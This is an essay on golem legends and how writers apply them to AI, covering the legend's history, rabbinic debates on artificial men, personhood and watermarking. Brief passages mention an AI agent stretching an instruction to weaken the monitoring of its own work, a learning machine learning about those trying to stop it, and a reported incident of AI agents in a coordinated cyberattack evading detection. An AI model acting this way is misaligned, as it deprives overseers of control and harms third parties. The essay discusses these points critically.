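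According to Dekel and Gurley's *The Golem, the Ghost, and the Rose* (2025), the earliest known story of the Maharal's golem is in an 1834 novel by Seligmann Kohn. In 1847 Leopold Weisel, a physician and folklorist, published the version that became standard. These dates count against Schäfer's claim that Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" is a direct descendant of the Prague golem. Goethe wrote the poem in 1797, decades before the first known story of the Maharal's golem, and its plot goes back to the Greek satirist Lucian. Gelbin's suggestion that Goethe was a model for later golem stories fits the dates better.

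Weisel's golem is a servant, but the golem who defends Jews against their enemies dates from the end of the nineteenth century. Jewish Review of Books describes an 1893 satire by the Yiddish writer I. L. Peretz. In it, the golem saves the Jews of Prague from a massacre so effectively that they beg the rabbi to stop him, because soon no gentiles will be left to heat their ovens on the Sabbath.

In 1909 Yudl Rosenberg, a Polish rabbi, published the book that made the golem famous as a protector. Humanities' *Golem Revival* (2008) attributes its twenty tales to the imagination of a "business-savvy" author, though Rosenberg claimed to have found them in a manuscript by the Maharal's son-in-law. In the tales, the golem foils plots to accuse Jews of ritual murder, known as the blood libel. Leiman reports that nobody has found any evidence that the Maharal ever fought such an accusation, and that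 Rosenberg's golem never kills anyone. The golem hardly gets out of control either. Rubin points to Grimm, Paul Wegener's film *The Golem: How He Came into the World* (1920) and H. Leivick's Yiddish play of 1921 as sources of the violent golem.

Many people know a composite golem story, in which a rabbi makes a golem to protect the ghetto and it then turns destructive. The story's parts come from a seventeenth-century letter by a Christian, a nineteenth-century Prague folktale and a 1909 forgery. Peretz had combined protection with rampage as a joke, but plays and films made the combination familiar.

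### Making under limits

Some writers take nearly the opposite lesson from the golem, that people may make powerful things if they do it wisely. Rabbi Byron Sherwin argued this in *Golems Among Us* (2004), which Rubin examines at length. Sherwin took an odd phrase in the Hebrew of Genesis 2:3 to mean that God created the world "to be made", leaving people to finish it. On this view, altering nature is not an offence against God. Sherwin found a precedent for genetically modified food in the calf that two rabbis of the Talmud made for their Sabbath dinner.

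Sherwin used the word "golem" for nearly anything that people devise, including the modern state and the business corporation, which resembles a golem because words create it and can dissolve it. He approved of genetic engineering under conditions, but thought that merging people with machines would violate human nature. In his view, the wisdom a maker needs is above all "knowing when to stop", as God did on the seventh day. He thought we should stop when our creations threaten the people they were meant to help, go out of control or become our masters.

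Rubin remarks that it would be nice if wisdom included stopping well before a machine becomes the master. This is a serious objection to Sherwin's rule as a guide to control, because someone who waits that long is in the position of Eliyahu of Chelm, who couldn't reach his golem's forehead.

Rubin argues mainly from history. Idel observed that, across a large part of the literature, the overwhelming majority of cases involve no substantial practical use of the golem. Rubin extends this to the whole tradition and adds that the useless golem is usually harmless too. He concludes that making a golem expressed piety and esoteric learning, "Torah for its own sake". In his view, Sherwin therefore drew his lessons about useful technology from a golem quite unlike the one Jews had discussed for some fifteen centuries.

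He also checks Sherwin's proof text, a Talmudic passage about becoming God's partner in the work of creation. The person in the passage is a judge who gives a completely true verdict, and he is only considered "as if" he were a partner. The passage is praise for accurate judgement and has no obvious bearing on technology.

Extending Idel's remark to the entire tradition goes too far, because it leaves little room for the working golems of popular legend, which were circulating some four centuries before Rosenberg. Rubin grants that the rabbis' calf gives Sherwin better support, but answers that later writers on the golem showed little interest in it. Rubin's point about the makers still holds. In the older texts, only people with exceptional learning and discipline could make a golem, a restriction that also exalted the elite who told the stories. Sherwin instead asked scientists for gratitude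 and humility, which are much easier to profess. Rubin notes that Sherwin did not propose that engineers first study at a yeshiva. Nothing comparable limits who can build powerful software, so the old stories give us no reason to assume that its makers will be wise.

In *Autonomy, Automatons, Golems, and Dybbuks*, Michael Rosen, an attorney in Israel, applies the permissive reading directly to AI. He sorts opinion on AI into four camps, according to whether people think machines act independently or only reflect what humans put into them, and whether they welcome or dislike the result. He finds something right in each camp and proposes Jewish legend as a supplement. He uses the golem as a model of something that people make for a good purpose and must always be able to stop.

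Rosen's second model is the dybbuk, a spirit that takes over a human body. He draws on the psychologist Yoram Bilu, who studied records of exorcisms in Jewish communities. Bilu argued that a possessed person could voice forbidden desires, and that the exorcism then reinforced the community's rules. For Rosen, AI likewise shows people their own biases and wishes in a form they did not predict. The comparison suits a system trained on human writing, and it does not depend on the creature going on a rampage. Rosen's book *Like Silicon from Clay* (2025) adds a third figure, the maggid, a heavenly spirit that teaches a scholar.

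Rosen's history of the golem is less careful. He writes that medieval and early modern Jews imagined it as a saviour from persecution, but the golem has had that role only from about the late nineteenth century. He quotes the Talmud as saying that Rava created a man "through the mystical codes within the Sefer Yetzirah", but those words are not in the Aramaic. He compares Eleazar of Worms's ritual to programming, but the English translation he uses already has the makers "program the alphabets". He also takes Zeira's order to Rava's man to return to dust as proof that human creators keep control of what they create, although Zeira had not created the man.

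Rosen concedes that his conclusion, to embrace the technology but set limits on it, is not very controversial. One can reach it without drawing on the golem tradition, and the older golem texts support it less than he suggests.

### A late story can still fit

This dating doesn't show that the warning is wrong. People may use a story from 1847 to think about machines as freely as one from the Talmud, but they cannot accurately present the runaway golem as ancient Jewish wisdom about machines. The comparison with technology is still nearly as old as the Prague legend itself. Gelbin quotes Weisel's description of the Maharal as "a skilled mechanic who made himself an automaton". The Czech playwright Karel Čapek, whose *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", called the robot "the Golem made flesh by mass production".

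The golem story is rather too comforting as a lesson in controlling machines. As Rubin notes, people who prefer the golem to Frankenstein's monster like that someone always subdues it. Erasing the letter on its forehead stops it every time, even when doing so kills the man who erases it. Arnold's golem never learns to guard its forehead. The story leaves out the ability to learn, which Scholem praised in the new golem in 1965. A machine that learns may also learn about the people trying to stop it.

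The golem's literal-mindedness is also an imperfect guide to AI. An AI agent that took a routine instruction as permission to weaken the monitoring of its own work would be going beyond the instruction's wording, which a literal-minded golem would not do.

Edan Dekel and Gantt Gurley shift attention from the golem to the rabbi. In the University of Oregon's *A folklore legend about power and its limits*, Gurley explains that the early legend expressed a community's fear of what happens when one person has too much power and commits a forbidden act, in this case using God's name to imitate creation. This is close to Scholem's idea of rivalry with God, but Gurley focuses on the neighbours who have to live with the result. He mentions AI, which is developing with few guardrails, as a likely subject for new legends of this kind. His reading fits the Prague story, in which the rabbi alone makes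 a decision that puts everyone at risk.

Such readings can also be a way to avoid the practical problem. Rabbi Max Hollander (2026), in *Jews are having the wrong conversation about artificial intelligence*, complained that the Jewish discussions of AI he had seen focused on philosophical questions, such as what it means to be human, and on uses for AI in communal institutions. He thought these topics worthwhile, but wanted Jews to ask what responsibility they have for making the technology safe. His main evidence was a July 2026 incident in which, he wrote, 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in a coordinated cyberattack on the software company Hugging Face and tried to avoid detection. He compared AI safety to civil rights and the climate, causes for which Jews have organised.

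Hollander's complaint is only partly fair to the writers on the golem, since Sherwin and Rosen both insist on limits. But they expect those limits to come mainly from the maker's wisdom and good intentions, while Hollander wants a community that builds none of these systems to push to have them regulated.

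## Speech, moral status and responsibility

Hollander wants Jews to ask what people may build, while other writers ask what sort of thing people have already built. They often begin with the man Rava made, whom Rabbi Zeira recognized as artificial when he did not answer. Dauber (2023), in *Three Golems I Have Known*, calls the scene "a Talmudic Turing test". In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a judge holds typed conversations with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. Dauber thinks the story makes speech the defining mark of a person.

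If he is right, the consequences for AI are large, because machines now converse fluently, but the story supports a weaker claim. Zeira learns from the man's silence that a colleague made him, and the Talmud does not say what Zeira would have done if the man had answered. Silence also can't have been the whole test, since Jewish law protects human beings who cannot speak.

### What "speech" meant

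Later readers attributed the silence of Rava's man to his lack of a soul. In Genesis 2:7, Adam becomes "a living soul" when God breathes into him, but Onkelos, the standard Aramaic translation, has "a speaking spirit". Olam Hahalachah's *אדם הנברא בספר יצירה* (2025), a survey of rabbinic opinion on men created with *Sefer Yetzirah*, uses the Aramaic to explain the silence. A human maker can supply the spirit that keeps a body alive, but speech comes from the soul, which only God gives. Samuel Edels, a seventeenth-century Polish commentator, also thought the man did not answer because he had no soul.

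The German author Shimshon ben Shmuel used wordplay to class the living golem as dead. The last letters of the four Hebrew words for "and he breathed into his nostrils the breath of life" spell *hotam*, "seal", and the Talmud says that God's seal is *emet*, "truth". Shimshon infers that God sealed Adam with *emet*, and he calls the golem *met*, "dead", because it lacks this seal. In Idel's translation, Shimshon says that a golem's maker cannot give it "knowledge of divine issues and speech", so a creature that merely talked would not have satisfied him.

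The Maharal explained the silence of the man Rava created by a general rule that no maker can produce his own equal. Although he accepts, just before discussing this man, that righteous people who cleave completely to God can create a world, his rule implies that even they could not create a person able to converse with them.

The Maharal's rule implies that no human will ever build a thing that speaks. Anyone who accepts it today must either credit chatbots with a "speaking soul" or conclude that the Maharal meant more by speech than fluent sentences. The second reading is much more natural. Isaac of Acre, who believed that Jeremiah's golem could speak, used "speaking soul" for a grade of soul above the animal one and linked it with intellect.

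This reading has a problem, though, because nobody can observe a soul directly. Talk was good evidence of a soul as long as people knew of nothing without one that could talk. Language models can now talk fluently after training on enormous amounts of human writing, so fluent talk is weaker evidence of a soul, or of a mind, than it used to be, though this does not show that the models lack either.

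Descartes faced the same problem in secular form. In a passage from 1637 that Sefaria's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Minyans?* places beside Rava's story, he granted that a machine might utter words but found it inconceivable that it could arrange them to answer whatever people said to it, "as the dullest of men can do". He argued that reason works in every situation, while a machine would need a separate part for each. This prediction about engineering was wrong. Shimshon's view has held up better only because nobody knows how to test whether a machine knows God.

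### Can a golem complete a minyan?

The rabbinic text that writers on AI cite most is *Chakham Tzvi 93*, a short responsum (a written answer to a question of Jewish law) by Zvi Ashkenazi (1656–1718). Ashkenazi, a former chief rabbi of Amsterdam, was a descendant of Eliyahu of Chelm and the father of Jacob Emden. He asks whether a man made with *Sefer Yetzirah* counts towards a minyan, the ten people whom Jewish law requires for certain public prayers. Jewish Journal's *Of Monsters and Minyans* (2025) remarks that the responsum turns up in countless discussions of AI and Judaism.

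Ashkenazi starts with a verse in Leviticus that seems to exclude the golem. God says, "I shall be sanctified within the children of Israel", and a golem is not a child of Israel. He then finds an argument for including it. The Bible credits King Saul's daughter Michal with five sons, although her sister Merav gave birth to them. The Talmud explains that Michal raised them, and that Scripture treats anyone who raises an orphan at home as the child's parent. If raising a child can make someone a parent, perhaps making a golem can too, in which case the golem would be the offspring of the righteous man who made it, and so an Israelite.

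Ashkenazi settles the matter by pointing to Rabbi Zeira, who told Rava's man to return to his dust. Ashkenazi says plainly that Zeira killed the man, but he does not think this was murder. Genesis 9:6 is usually translated "Whoever sheds the blood of man, by man shall his blood be shed", but the Hebrew also allows "whoever sheds the blood of man in man". Ashkenazi takes "man in man" to mean a human being who formed inside another, as a fetus does in the womb. Rava's man did not form this way, so the ban on bloodshed did not cover him.

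Even so, Ashkenazi reasons, Zeira should not have destroyed the man if he was useful, and he would have been useful if he could complete a minyan. Because Zeira did destroy him, Ashkenazi concludes that the man could not have counted toward one.

Speech plays no part in Ashkenazi's ruling, and he does not mention that the man was silent. A chatbot would fail his test however well it talked, because it was not formed in a womb.

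Ashkenazi's argument has several problems. If Zeira would never have destroyed anything useful, Rava's man must have had no use, yet in stories about Ashkenazi's own ancestor, he put a golem to hard work. A rule that protects only people formed in a womb would leave Adam unprotected, and Ashkenazi admits that the verse has other interpretations. An essay in Jewish Vues calls his reasoning "hardly rigorous" because he draws law from stories that nobody has to take literally.

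Modern writers also misreport Ashkenazi's responsum. Jewish Vues says that Zeira made the golem himself, and that Ashkenazi inferred from the killing that the golem was not truly alive. Dauber writes that Ashkenazi thought a golem could not replicate some aspect of humanity, which the responsum does not say. He also quotes a story about Eliyahu's golem growing dangerously large as though it were part of the responsum.

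That story comes from Emden, whom Olam Hahalachah quotes as saying he heard it from his father. Emden was blunter than his father about what a golem is, classing it as an animal in human form.

Idel's *Golem* has a chapter on Jewish law, followed by one on golems and sex. Both subjects appear in the earliest legal discussion that Olam Hahalachah found, by Isaiah Horowitz in the seventeenth century. In a midrash, Joseph tells his father that his brothers ate flesh from living animals and behaved improperly with women. Horowitz defended the brothers by suggesting that they had made both the animal and the woman with *Sefer Yetzirah*. He reasoned that the prohibitions did not apply because neither had been born. Moses Sofer, a leading authority of the early nineteenth century, could accept this explanation for the animal but refused to believe that Jacob's sons had used holy names to make a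 woman for their amusement. Jewish Vues points out that Horowitz's principle, applied generally, would permit an assault on a lifelike female robot.

Olam Hahalachah argues that Ashkenazi disagreed with Horowitz and considered a golem human, because otherwise he would hardly have asked whether to count it in a minyan. Yehudah Aszod, a nineteenth-century Hungarian rabbi, reasoned similarly. Some authorities do not count a sleeping man because they hold that his soul leaves him while he sleeps, and they would reject a soulless golem at once. Ashkenazi needed an argument to reject it, so Aszod concluded that he must have been willing to count sleepers. If these readings are right, Ashkenazi considered a golem human enough for the question to arise but not human enough for killing it to be murder.

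Other rabbis looked for better proof of the ruling. Rabbi Eliezer once freed his slave to complete the ten, although the Talmud discourages this. If a golem would do, he could have made one instead. Chaim Azulai replied in the eighteenth century that Eliezer might have been too pious to make a golem, or short of time. It may also have been the Sabbath, when making a man could count as the forbidden work of building.

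### Who answers for a machine that talks?

Gil Student, an American rabbi, thinks people should stop asking whether machines are like us. In *The AI Age Is Today's Iron Age* (2026), he compares AI to the metal tools of Tubal-Cain, the Bible's first smith, whom a midrash accuses of arming murderers. "AI is a tool", he writes, and the question is what people intend to do with it. He considers its speech one of its most dangerous features. A chatbot feels like a partner because it remembers what the user said and apologises when corrected, but Student says this feeling is false.

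This position is strong on the harm that people do with AI, because a tool cannot be blamed for what its user does. It is weaker on whether people could ever harm an AI. Student considers AI consciousness irrelevant for his purposes, but anyone asking whether a machine can suffer must also ask whether it is conscious.

Joan Cwaik, an Argentine writer on technology, explains more clearly how chatbots have changed the old test. His Perfil column, *El golem no contestaba* ("The golem did not answer", 2026), appeared in November, days after Pope Leo XIV warned AI researchers that giving machines rights could hide human responsibility. Cwaik points out that if Zeira spoke to a chatbot today, he would get a friendly and well-written reply. The question is now the opposite one, whether something that talks so well can still be nobody. Leo thinks it can. Cwaik adds that much of the industry agrees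 in public but gives its assistants names and personalities.

Cwaik's own concern is liability. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed legal personality for companies run by AI, and Cwaik concedes that this has some logic, since a company with assets can pay compensation. He objects that it would draw attention away from the people who programmed the system and leave the victim to argue with something that isn't human. He compares these programmers to the rabbi behind every golem, who should answer for it when something goes wrong.

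The Prague legend supports Cwaik's principle that responsibility cannot pass from a maker to his creation, since nobody in it thinks of putting the golem on trial. Cwaik says that Zeira returns the man to dust for the same reason, but the Talmud doesn't support this reading. Zeira never reproaches Rava, who made the man, and only the man suffers, though he has done no damage. The principle is sound even without this story. Legal personality also need not imply a soul or a mind. Companies already have it, and Sherwin called the corporation a golem for related reasons.

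Mois Navon, an Orthodox rabbi and former Mobileye engineer, was one of four designers of the company's first driver-assistance chip. He now heads a centre for AI ethics and Jewish philosophy at Bar-Ilan University. In April 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, brought him and nineteen other religious scholars to its San Francisco headquarters for two days of private discussion. According to ynet's *אנשים יוצרים קשר רגשי עם הבינה המלאכותית, אבל ה–AI לא חי* (2026), he told the company's leaders that if they believed Claude was human, they were in effect employing slaves.

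Navon does not believe it himself. He says that Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, showed the visitors "emotion vectors", patterns inside the model that correspond to states such as love, shame or anger, and that the company can turn up or down. Navon accepts that the model has a functional psychology but denies that it has any subjective experience. In his view, it uses statistics to join letters together, fast enough that it seems to understand. Eleazar of Worms, by contrast, thought that joining letters was how one brought a body to life.

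Navon's remark is most useful as a conditional, because it then applies even to people who think he is wrong about Claude. A company cannot consistently treat a system as a person when describing its character and as equipment when putting it to work. But the condition is demanding, because the machine would need something like human moral status. Consciousness alone would not be enough, since many people who think oxen are conscious still accept using them to plough. As Navon reports it, Anthropic's people said that the behaviour was strange and that they could not ignore its resemblance to a human being's, which falls well short of believing that Claude is human.

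Navon's objection is a good moral judgement, but a modern one. The older sources do not state that owning a person is wrong. The story of Rabbi Eliezer takes slavery for granted, and the legal problem in it is that he freed his slave.

*Artificial Intelligence and Jewish Thought* (2024), a chapter in the *Cambridge Companion to Religion and Artificial Intelligence* that cites Idel's book, leaves more room for machines to count as persons. It holds that historical Jewish sources generally separate the value of human beings from their uniqueness, so people could choose to regard an AI as a person without making humans worth less. Ashkenazi's argument from the orphan also supports this view, because it allows a person to acquire a family, and the status that comes with it, without being born into that family. But a community's choice can only settle whom it counts in its prayers, not whether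 a machine feels pain.

The Cambridge chapter finds the idea of applying Jewish law to the moral agency of machines enticing but perhaps not very fruitful. It cites the most direct attempt to do so, Rabbi Daniel Nevins's *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* (2019), a responsum for the Rabbinical Assembly, the association of Conservative rabbis. Jewish Vues suggests an approach that does not require settling what a golem is. Nissim Gaon, an eleventh-century scholar in Tunisia, held that reason alone obliges people to obey some laws, including those against murder and theft. A reasoning machine might then have to obey them too, and people would have to refrain from harming it, whether or not it had a soul, because society would otherwise become chaotic.

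### From golem to digital person

In *How to Create a Golem*, the philosopher and psychologist Sanford Drob tries to say what a machine would need to be a person. He takes two points from Idel. The first is that some early Kabbalists thought only God's ten powers, the *sefirot*, could give an artificial man speech and a soul. The second is that a Jewish tradition equates "golem" with *tselem*, the word for the divine image in which God made Adam, so a complete golem would share in the image of God.

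Drob then replaces the ten *sefirot* with fourteen "modes of mind", among them experience, desire, imagination, personal identity, relationships and limitation. A digital person would have to perform all fourteen as well as humans do and also have real feelings and understanding. Otherwise it would be what philosophers call a zombie, which behaves like a person but experiences nothing.

None of Drob's fourteen traits comes from Idel, and Drob acknowledges that his choice is somewhat arbitrary. He defends the list by arguing that lacking any one of them would radically impoverish a person. But the list describes a full human life, which is a much higher standard than moral status requires. A newborn has little imagination or reflection, and someone with advanced dementia may have lost much of their sense of identity, yet both are still people.

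Vudka (2020), in *The Golem in the age of artificial intelligence*, calls the golem one of the earliest prototypes of AI. He says that the letters on its forehead nearly anticipate computer code, and that Jewish scripture treats speech as a barrier, "almost like a Turing test", that makers should not cross. To support this, he quotes Idel's remark that creating a speaking man would be a test of the maker's "religious perfection". Unlike the Turing test, however, the test Idel describes is of the rabbi rather than of what he makes. The Talmud does not forbid making a man who talks, and Isaac of Acre admired those who had done so. Vudka also writes that the golem turns on its makers in most stories, which is true of the films he discusses but not of the older texts.

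The most practical use of the tradition is an argument for labelling what machines write. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2022) propose in *The Ethical Need for Watermarks in Machine-Generated Language* that every sufficiently long machine-written text should carry a hidden mark of its origin. They took the method from the "Bible code", supposed messages in Genesis found by reading letters at equal intervals. Critics found equally impressive messages in *War and Peace*, but a language model could deliberately insert such a pattern, for example by making every sixty-fourth character an "o".

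The pattern would rarely appear by chance. If about 7 per cent of the letters in ordinary English are o's, the chance of finding one at each of the five right places is 0.07⁵, or roughly one in 600,000. A reader who does not know where the pattern starts must try sixty-four positions, which raises the chance of a false alarm to about one in 9,000. But adding or deleting a single letter shifts everything after it, so even light editing would break the pattern. It therefore fails Grinbaum and Adomaitis's requirement that the mark survive deliberate tampering.

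Lawmakers have since moved in the same direction. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect, a requirement originally set to start in August 2026. China has required both visible and hidden labels since September 2025.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis base their ethical argument on the story of Jeremiah's golem. In the version they use, the golem warns that people who meet a man in the street will not know whether God or Jeremiah made him. They add that a chatbot might likewise advise people to shut it down, and that people might take this meaningless output seriously. They argue that people must be able to tell machine writing from human writing to avoid such confusion.

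None of the three medieval versions that Idel translates contains the warning about strangers in the street. In them, the golem fears that people will abandon God for the men who made him, and he asks his makers to undo him. Labelling him would not help, because everyone in the parable of the builders knows who built what. He also already has a label on his forehead. In *Sefer Gematri'ot* it is the same word that God put on Adam's forehead, so it would not distinguish the golem from Adam.
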